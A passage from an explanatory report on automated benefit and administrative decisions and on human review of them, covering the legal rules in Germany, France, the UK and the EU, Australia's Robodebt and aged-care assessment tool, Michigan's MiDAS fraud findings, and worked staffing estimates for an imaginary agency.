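An agency doesn't need a caseworker to provide this kind of explanation, since software can fill in the sentence about wages. The right is also slow to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and the ruling was final, but she was still trying to enforce it when her case reached the Court of Justice, which gave its judgment in February 2025. OQ's case took more than five years from her complaint to the regulator to the Court's judgment, which is longer than a claimant with no income could wait.

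### Germany, France and the United Kingdom

Governments have made different choices about when a person must take part:

| Rule | When software may decide alone | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | A legal provision permits it, and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement | Decide the other cases |
| Germany: Social Code, Book X, section 31a | Nothing about the individual case calls for an official | Handle the cases that do |
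| France: data protection law of 2018 | The authority can explain the algorithm in detail and uses no sensitive data | Decide administrative appeals without relying on the algorithm alone |
| United Kingdom: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Generally, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Intervene when the affected person asks |

Section 35a has the most direct effect on staffing. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do, such as whether to waive a debt because repayment would cause hardship. If a tenth of the 1,700 claims that the imaginary agency automates involve a choice of this kind, its staff have to decide 170 more claims a week:

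(300 + 170) × 1.5 hours = 705 hours, and 705 ÷ 30 = 23.5, so the agency needs 24 caseworkers instead of 15.

These caseworkers would be a useful reserve if the software stopped, since they would need to know much of the law on ordinary claims. But the legislature can replace the discretion with a fixed rule, such as waiving every debt below €100. Software could then decide those claims too, and the agency would no longer need the extra nine people.

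Section 35a also does not govern social benefits or taxes, which have their own procedural codes. The social code's test is whether there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not mention discretion, though the need to exercise it would often be such a reason. In all these procedures, a German authority using automation must take account of relevant facts that a person supplies and the software would have missed, so someone has to read, or at least sort, what claimants write. Tax offices follow a similar rule and also select some returns for officials to check.

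French law focuses on human review at the appeal stage. In decision 2018-765 DC, the French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld a law that lets authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Council relied on the law's safeguards, which require the authority to disclose that it used an algorithm and to understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it handled the person's case. The Council therefore held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Anyone affected can lodge an administrative appeal, which the authority may not decide by algorithm alone.

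This expressly guarantees human review after a decision. At the 5 percent rate assumed earlier, the imaginary agency would need a little over four caseworkers to honour it properly. Yet French administrative law generally treats an appeal as rejected if the authority has not answered it within two months. The claimant can then go to court, even if no official has opened the file. An understaffed agency could therefore let appeals lapse without breaking the rule against deciding them by algorithm, at least if the rule is read literally.

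The UK kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU, then amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the British version. The new articles remove the general prohibition but keep restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They also give people an express right to human intervention after any significant decision that lacked "meaningful human involvement", including decisions by public bodies.

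British claimants therefore have an explicit right that EU claimants have only through the SCHUFA judges' interpretation of "suitable measures". But they have lost the protection of the default, because data protection law no longer requires a British agency to find a specific authorising law before it automates ordinary decisions, although the agency still needs a legal power to make them. If the imaginary agency were in Britain and used no sensitive data, it could cut its caseworkers from 44 to 15, plus a few reviewers, without a new law. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the government can influence how much work staff at its own agencies must do themselves.

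### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Commission wanted to clarify that the GDPR allows fully automated decisions when they meet specific conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That shift could matter even if the conditions stayed the same, because courts tend to read exceptions narrowly and the SCHUFA judges relied on there being a prohibition.

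Member states' governments resisted this part of the proposal in the Council of the EU. The Council's first compromise draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the presidency wrote in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that its second draft preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", as several governments had demanded.

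The drafts still eased the contract exception. The Council of the EU (2026) included a recital in its draft of 27 May under which a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Someone can now argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the company has staff who could do the work. The recital would weaken that argument, and so weaken one legal reason for companies to employ such staff. It would affect public bodies little because they rarely rely on this exception.

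The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not mention Article 22 among the main GDPR changes, which is consistent with the spring drafts but does not establish the exact wording. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions adopt a final text.

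### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes further duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Like the OMB memos, the Act does not cover software that only follows rules people wrote. Article 22 could therefore apply to benefits software that uses fixed rules, even though the AI Act does not.

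Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires an agency that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of an adverse decision with significant effects, including the role the AI played. This right can apply even if an official made the final decision.

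Article 26 comes closest to a staffing rule because it requires an agency to have capable people and give them authority. But it doesn't set a number of staff, and it lets the agency decide how to organise its resources for oversight. The imaginary agency might comply by training one supervisor to monitor the software and stop it when something looks wrong. That supervisor could halt 1,700 automated decisions a week but could make only 20 of them alone. Article 26 also requires an agency to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but it doesn't require the agency to have anyone ready to take over the cases.

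These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 29 June EU legislators adopted the AI part of the omnibus, which postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as deciding on benefits, and the later one covers AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help anyone before the high-risk rules apply. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they already used into compliance.

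## What did Australia change after Robodebt?

As of November 2026, Australia had no general law on automated government decisions, and Parliament had not passed a narrower bill that would let aged-care assessors overrule an algorithm. The government had agreed in 2023 to consider a general law after Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully claimed benefit debts from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automation.

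### How averaging created a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings by fortnight. The tax office had employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Robodebt software spread the tax-office figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software could calculate an overpayment.

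This works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that it is unlikely to work for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially likely to fail for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

An invented example shows how the error arises. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $150. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then the work dries up. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives the full $600 each time. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $26,000 that year. Averaging then gives:

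- Assumed earnings: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Assumed entitlement: $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $175 a fortnight
- False debt: ($600 − $175) × 13 = $5,525

She owes nothing. Averaging would have produced a false debt even if she had stayed on the benefit all year. Her wages would have reduced the benefit to zero in the 13 fortnights she worked, so her correct total would have been 13 × $600 = $7,800 for the other 13. Averaging gives 26 × $175 = $4,550, which leaves a false debt of $3,250. It overstates her entitlement in the fortnights she worked, but not by enough to offset the understatement in the others, because a benefit cannot fall below zero.

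A caseworker could have found the mistake by looking at her payslips. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed to it. Under Robodebt, the government used the averaged figure unless the recipient supplied information to replace it. It looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a notice in late 2016 might have needed six-year-old payslips.

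By then the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, LSJ reports. A caseworker at the imaginary benefits agency decides 20 claims a week, so checking 20,000 notices a week at the same rate would take 1,000 caseworkers. Robodebt left most of this work to the recipients. The Royal Commission concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

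### What the debts cost

During a class action, the Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. The court's slightly narrower declaration made a debt decision invalid if the government had relied solely on tax data and had no other evidence for its assumption, such as evidence that the person probably earned a steady wage. Officials could still use an average as a clue, but someone would have to look for the other evidence.

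According to Murphy, the unlawful debts totalled at least $1.763 billion, and the government had recovered about $751 million of that from about 381,000 people. The government had promised to withdraw the debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that in 2021 the government also agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs.

The claimants' lawyers later sought more compensation, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). It includes $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, or $3,800 each on average. The New Daily reports that the scheme cost the government more than $2.4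 billion in total. The class action began in 2019, so people with a very strong case waited more than six years for this part of the remedy.

### The two recommendations on automation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). It said that people should have a clear path to seek review of automated decisions, that departmental websites should disclose the automation and explain it in plain language, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (recommendation 17.2).

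Neither recommendation covers how many people should be available to carry out reviews, but three others are more relevant to that question. The Royal Commission recommended more face-to-face support for vulnerable people and more social workers. It also recommended that Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, not recover a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows recovery. Such a pause would be especially useful where reviewers are scarce. If someone had to wait 13 weeks for a review, as at the imaginary agency, the agency could not take the money in the meantime.

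The government published its response on 13 November 2023 and accepted both recommendations on automation. This committed it to very little, because both were only recommendations to "consider" something. A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "Ongoing". The new debt-recovery policy was also unfinished. Work was continuing on the recommendations on face-to-face support and social workers, which the government had accepted only in principle.

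The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on safeguards between 13 November 2024 and 15 January 2025. It spoke with 46 stakeholders, including disability, social security and migration groups, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government named regulation of automated decisions as one of five AI safety priorities and assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework. As of 5 November, the government had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

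### Notice without review

The measures that apply across the federal government deal mainly with publishing information:

| Measure | Status | Notice | Human review of the decision | Staff able to decide afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act | In force | Agencies publish information about their decision-making powers and rules | Not required | Not required |
| Federal policy on AI in government | In force | Agencies publish AI transparency statements | No individual right | No minimum |
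| Privacy Act amendment | Due to start on 10 December 2026 | Privacy policies describe the use of personal data in automated decisions | Not required | Not required |
| Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill | Before the House of Representatives | Agencies tell the person affected and explain the decision | Right to request review | No known minimum |

The government was already planning the Privacy Act change in 2023, when Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after Robodebt* reported that privacy policies would have to mention the data used in "substantially automated decisions". The casual worker in the example could learn from this general notice that an agency feeds tax data into its software, but not that the software had averaged her wages. The amendment also would not give her a caseworker to look at her payslips.

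Agencies have also been slow to meet their existing disclosure duties. The Freedom of Information Act requires them to publish details of their decision-making powers as far as practicable, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the regulator for privacy and freedom of information, checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Another nine referred to automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention them. Some of these 19 agencies may not have been using their authority, but visitors to their websites could not tell.

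AI transparency statements also leave a gap, because a lot of government automation is not AI. IDM reports that one regulator told the public it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The regulator's statement could still be true, because calculating fees does not require AI. Robodebt itself needed only division and subtraction, so an agency could run a similar scheme and truthfully say it used no AI.

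The bill in the table would go further. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced it on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's machine-written summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, and require risk assessments and human accountability. The limit on discretion resembles section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act and would also keep some caseworkers deciding cases. But Chaney does not have the support of a government majority, and the bill was still in the House in early November.

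The government has meanwhile proposed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Its 2026 bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, argued that the bill lacks adequate safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review, iTnews reports.

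### The aged-care algorithm

As reported, Australian aged-care assessors cannot override the algorithms used to assess older people for subsidised care at home. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each applicant and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. Assessors help prepare the support plan and approve some services, but they cannot replace the result on eligibility, funding or priority even if they consider it clinically inappropriate, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

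The eight funding levels run from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, and being placed one level too low can cost a person between $5,300 and $20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. One family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that their mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite having a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs.

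HelloCare (2025) reports that the department's May 2025 guide for assessors allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the tool had override buttons. The government removed that power before the new system began. Emails released by the Department of Health and Aged Care (2026) show officials circulating "Dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, weeks before the launch.

Consistency was the main reason. If assessors can change the result, two people with the same needs may get different amounts depending on who assesses them. This is a serious argument, particularly when thousands of people compete for a limited budget. But a rule can be applied consistently and still give wrong results, as Robodebt's averaging did. To show that the algorithm gives people the right level of support, the government would need evidence connecting assessments with the care people later needed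 and how well it worked. Hindustan Times found no such published evidence. Experts had instead scored how much support they thought different answers implied.

According to HelloCare, the department also insists that the tool is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not AI. If so, the American memos and the EU's AI Act would not cover it. But those rules also prevent assessors from correcting a result they can see is wrong.

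### Reviews that return to the algorithm

Applicants can ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. But a member of parliament wrote in The New Daily (2026) that a reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If so, an applicant who wins an appeal may get the same result unless the second assessor enters different answers.

A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes, as of July 2026:

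| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59 percent of the decisions they upheld, changed or set aside (132 of 224). This suggests that reviewers found real problems, but it does not mean that 59 percent of all results are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist. The word "varied" is also hard to reconcile with the member of parliament's account, unless reviewers varied a result by correcting an answer and running the algorithm again.

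Almost as many people withdrew as received a decision. The figures do not include their reasons for withdrawing. Some may have got what they wanted another way, for example through a new assessment, and others may have given up.

### Pressure for an override

In July 2026 the government announced that assessors could refer results to the department if they believed them to be wrong. Assessors still could not correct the results themselves. Meanwhile, the Senate passed a bill, introduced by the opposition's Anne Ruston, that would make the tool support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it. Under the bill, assessors could change an inaccurate result, notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since November 2025 could seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). The bill had not passed the House of Representatives when iTnews reported on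 it in July.

Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson's report followed on 26 October. He found that the department had implemented the system unreasonably and "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He made ten recommendations, including changing the law to let assessors override mistaken results. He also doubted that the July referral procedure was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's reporting.

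Anderson called for an independent review of whether the algorithm is clinically sound but did not test this himself, so his report is stronger evidence about the law and management of the system than about how often it gets people's needs wrong. He also found that the department had not carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency. It had published some of the scoring rules on 6 October, nearly a year after the system started.

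The government has responded with more review. On 16 October it announced a new route for some decisions. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the route will cover exceptional circumstances and is expected to begin in January 2027. Ministers also promised to publish an independent review of the assessment process in the first half of that year. In its November interim report, a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

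Unlike Colorado's hotline staff, the assessors already meet the applicants and have their answers. There are also enough assessors to interview everyone who applies. They clearly lack the legal authority to change the result, but Parliament could restore it without hiring an equivalent workforce. Their training is less certain, since UA.News reports that the department had not checked whether all of them held the required clinical qualifications.

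It also matters where the authority sits. Suppose the imaginary agency had an assessor meet each of its 2,000 weekly claimants, and the assessors disagreed with the software in 5 percent of cases. With an override, they could correct those 100 results during the assessment. If they had to refer the cases to head office, and each took 1.5 hours to decide again:

100 × 1.5 hours = 150 hours a week, and 150 ÷ 30 = 5, so head office would need five more caseworkers.

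If head office had only one, 80 of the 100 would join a queue each week, even though a trained person had already examined every case.

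## Does an opt-out protect people better than an appeal?

An opt-out can prevent harm that an appeal can only repair later, but it protects only people who choose it before the system has done anything wrong. People deciding whether to appeal already know that something has gone wrong, if the agency's notice reached them. But judging by figures from Michigan's unemployment benefits, fewer than one in ten appeal, even when they would almost certainly win.

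| | Opt-out | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Anyone who would rather have a person decide | People who think a decision is wrong |
| When harm occurs | The person avoids the software's mistakes but may wait longer for a first decision | Often before anyone reviews the case |
| What the person needs to know | That software will decide, and that there is an alternative | That there is a decision, what is wrong with it and when the deadline falls |
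| Which errors it deals with | Those the software would have made in the cases that leave it | Those that people notice and can prove |
| What casework it sustains | Ordinary cases from start to finish | Mostly disputed refusals |

If the software stops, it matters what kind of cases staff are used to handling. Caseworkers who handle opt-outs keep practising the ordinary job, while staff who review appeals rarely see a routine claim.

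### A year at the imaginary agency

The imaginary benefits agency receives its usual 2,000 claims a week, or 100,000 in a year of 50 working weeks. To keep the comparison simple, suppose software now decides all of them and wrongly refuses 5,000. One caseworker has 1,500 hours a year, enough for 1,000 cases.

Suppose 1,000 people appeal. Half of them have a good case, and 60 percent of those win:

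The 1,000 appeals correct 300 of the 5,000 errors (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6), or 6 percent. At 1.5 hours each, the appeals take 1,500 hours, which is the work of one caseworker.

Now suppose that 2 percent of applicants opt out instead:

If 2% of 100,000 applicants opt out, their 2,000 cases take 3,000 hours, which is work for two caseworkers. If the software's errors are spread evenly across applicants, those who opt out avoid 2% of its 5,000 wrongful refusals, or 100.

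The other 4,900 refusals stand, and the figure of 100 is right only if caseworkers make no mistakes. Appeals correct three times as many errors with half the staff because staff spend their time on disputed decisions. The opt-out would correct as many if people whom the software would wrongly refuse were three times as likely as others to use it. That could happen if, for example, casual workers had heard that the system handled irregular wages badly.

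An agency that offered both an opt-out and an appeal would keep three of its original 100 caseworkers. If the software stopped, those three could decide 60 of the week's 2,000 claims.

The 2 percent is a guess, because measured rates for benefit decisions are hard to find. For appeals, Michigan provides some real figures.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

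MiDAS followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a claimants' lawsuit, sets out the process:

1. The software found a discrepancy, such as wages that an employer had reported and the claimant had not.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People with online accounts had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14.
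3. If no reply came, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers had the same effect, even if the claimant wrote that she had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collecting the money, if necessary from tax refunds and then from wages.

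The finding was of deliberate fraud, but nothing in the program could establish intent. The complaint summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeal ruling from the Sixth Circuit, alleged that ticking any of the available answers, including "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason", led to a finding of fraud.

Michigan also made Robodebt's mistake of averaging wages, spreading a quarter's earnings over its weeks. Averaging played a part in 72 percent of one group of 6,872 findings that the agency later reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

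A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought such findings were too harsh on claimants. The agency went further and let the software make many findings on its own.

### The error rate

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told its director that the software was finding fraud too often. People then reviewed the old cases. In a first batch of 22,427 they judged 93 percent of the findings wrong, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for findings that nobody had appealed:

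| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the software flagged the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The reviewers reversed 43,928 findings, 70 percent of the total, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, an article from SBAM, the state's small-business association.

In most of the reversed cases, the finding of fraud was wrong because the claimant had received benefits she was not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. She might still owe the benefits, but not a penalty of up to four times as much. The lower reversal rate for investigators is encouraging, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

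### What claimants had to do to be heard

Before appealing, a claimant had to notice the accusation. Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the lawsuit its name, stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The following May, the agency posted a fraud questionnaire in her online account and emailed her to check the account. She no longer needed benefits and admitted she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. A year later the agency, using MiDAS, treated her silence as fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

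Phoning the agency often did not help. According to the complaint, as summarised by the Sixth Circuit, the state auditor found that the agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered. In a 2021 ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that people who rang the collections unit about an appeal had to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. The head of the collections unit had no power to stop collection, so even callers who reached her team could only complain.

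Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). One representative for claimants complained to the station that people took time off work to attend hearings in person, and the judge then dismissed the case when they arrived.

On paper, claimants had good appeal rights. They could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit relied partly on these stages when it granted immunity to two agency supervisors. By then only four claimants remained in that part of the case, and none had lost money until months or years after the finding. The court did not decide whether the agency's forms were constitutional.

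An opt-out would probably have helped even fewer people. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, received her last benefits in March 2012, a year and a half before MiDAS existed, so she could not have opted out when she applied. In principle, Cahoo could have opted out, but only if the agency had offered the choice with the questionnaire she never answered. Even the opt-out in the Biden administration's M-24-10 did not cover systems used solely to deal with fraud.

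### How many people appeal, and how many win

The Michigan review counted 4,955 fraud cases that appeals had already resolved, alongside the 62,784 that nobody had appealed:

4,955 ÷ (4,955 + 62,784) = 7.3 percent.

The state auditor found that judges affirmed fraud in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If the other 92 percent all counted as wins, and the rate held for all 4,955 cases, appeals overturned about 4,560 findings. The review reversed another 43,928, so appeals corrected roughly 9 percent of about 48,500 mistaken findings.

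This estimate is rough, since the auditor may have looked at a different set of appeals. Still, weak cases probably don't explain the low number of appeals, since most of the people who didn't appeal had also been wrongly accused. A more plausible reason is the agency's notices, which the state auditor found were inadequate in 2014 and prevented timely appeals.

Ordinary decisions are harder to overturn. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard. Australian reviewers changed a higher share, 59 percent, of the aged-care decisions on which they ruled. In the imaginary agency's example only 300 of 1,000 appeals succeeded, so it may be too pessimistic. With Michigan's 41 percent:

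1,000 × 0.41 = 410 errors corrected, or about 8 percent of the 5,000.

Take-up of appeals elsewhere could be well above or below Michigan's. Poor notices kept people there from appealing, but large penalties gave them an unusually strong reason to appeal. Comparable figures for other benefits would help much. On the available evidence, an agency that relies on appeals can expect to leave more than 90 percent of its wrongful refusals uncorrected.

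Each appeal may also require less human work. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and documents, and hoped to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A human referee would sign or revise each draft. If the imaginary agency's 1,000 appeals took five minutes each, they would occupy one caseworker for less than three weeks a year. Nobody at the agency would get much practice at deciding claims, even though it still had an appeal process.

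### France's substitute route

French judges have required something between an opt-out and an appeal. In 2021 the government made foreigners apply online for certain residence permits, including those for students. The Conseil d'État (2022), France's highest administrative court, held that the government can make an online service compulsory only if people keep normal access to the public service and can exercise their rights in practice.

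For residence permits, this means the government must help applicants who lack digital tools or struggle with the process, in person if necessary. If someone still cannot apply because of the website's design or the way it works, the government must accept the application by another route. The decree provided for help but not for another route, so the judges partly annulled it.

A rule like this would have suited Bill Baine in Colorado, whose face the software rejected. But it is narrower than an opt-out, because applicants have to try the website and ask for help first. It also concerns only how people apply, so it doesn't guarantee that a person will decide the application. Officials may decide applications that arrive online, and software could process ones that arrive on paper.

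After the ruling, the government took ten months to issue a new decree, which still had no effect in April 2023 because a further order setting out the details was missing, according to LDH's *Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* (2023). LDH, a human rights league, also accused the prefectures, the state's local offices, of ignoring their obligations. It had helped to bring the case, so it was not neutral. But the Cour administrative d'appel de Lyon (2024) describes a related problem. From April 2023 the Rhône prefecture's contact form made people choose from a list of permits for which they could apply on paper. The list omitted some, such as certain permits based on private and family life, so even applicants who were exempt from using the website might not find theirs.

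Paper forms also need staff to read them. France's national auditors had called recent job cuts in the prefectures unrealistic, and a report by the country's ombudswoman linked the cuts to longer waits for foreign residents, according to vie-publique.fr's *Services publics : des difficultés d'accès selon le Défenseur des droits* (2023).

### Is a human decision worth a right?

Some legal scholars doubt that people should have a general right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for the right and finds each wanting. He would prefer a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

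Michigan's experience partly supports his view. Staff there could also make fraud findings, but they used the same logic trees as MiDAS, so a claimant who insisted on a person might have got the same wrong answer more slowly. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped claimants and later ran the agency, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators can be good in itself, since computers are more consistent and cost less. He objected that MiDAS caught too many innocent people.

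Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is harsher about the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. He considers several purposes for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed to achieve any of them. He wants the law to foster people's agency in other ways, because putting a human in the loop is no longer enough.

A right to a better decision has a practical weakness, which is that a claimant can't tell from one letter how often a system is wrong. Someone has to test the system, and in Michigan that took pressure from a member of Congress and a legal settlement in which the state agreed to review its findings. The review then reversed nearly ten times as many findings as appeals had, without claimants having to appeal. But it needed people who could decide cases. At the imaginary agency's speed:

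62,784 cases × 1.5 hours = 94,176 hours, and 94,176 ÷ 1,500 = 63 caseworkers for a year.

An agency that had kept only three caseworkers to handle appeals and opt-outs would need about 21 years. Huq's alternative may therefore depend more on manual capacity than the right he rejects does, at least when a system has gone badly wrong.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) challenge the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines will improve on them. They argue that this comparison neglects the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Deciding whether someone lied or misunderstood a form seems to involve such considerations, and the Michigan staff who hesitated to find fraud may have understood that question better than the consultants did.

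This is a good argument for having a person decide certain questions in every case, rather than letting people opt out of automation. The US Department of Labor took that position in September 2015, when it told Michigan that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Such a rule protects people who never open their post, but it requires far more casework than either an opt-out or an appeal.

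### The right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should be able to challenge AI decisions under a right modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. They want this right to supplement the regulation of whole systems. Brazil's 2018 data protection law already lets people request a review of automated decisions.

A challenge can bring in facts that no audit of the agency's own files would find. The Michigan agency acknowledged that hearings often produced information it had never received. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Michigan's appeals gave warning of such errors, since judges were affirming so few of the automatic findings, but the findings continued for 22 months. Lost appeals help other people only if the agency counts them and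 acts on the pattern.

A right to contest has to mean more than having an appeals procedure, because Michigan already had one with several stages. To be of much use, it would need notices that state the accusation, deadlines that start when people learn of the accusation, and enough reviewers to keep up with appeals. These changes would lead more people to appeal. If half of the imaginary agency's 5,000 wrongly refused claimants appealed, along with 500 others, the agency would need three caseworkers for appeals instead of one.

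### Slower and less fair

People who choose the human alternative may wait longer, and the wait grows with its popularity. Suppose 5 percent of the imaginary agency's applicants opt out, when it has staffed for 2 percent. Its two caseworkers receive 100 claims a week and decide 40, so after ten weeks 600 people are waiting:

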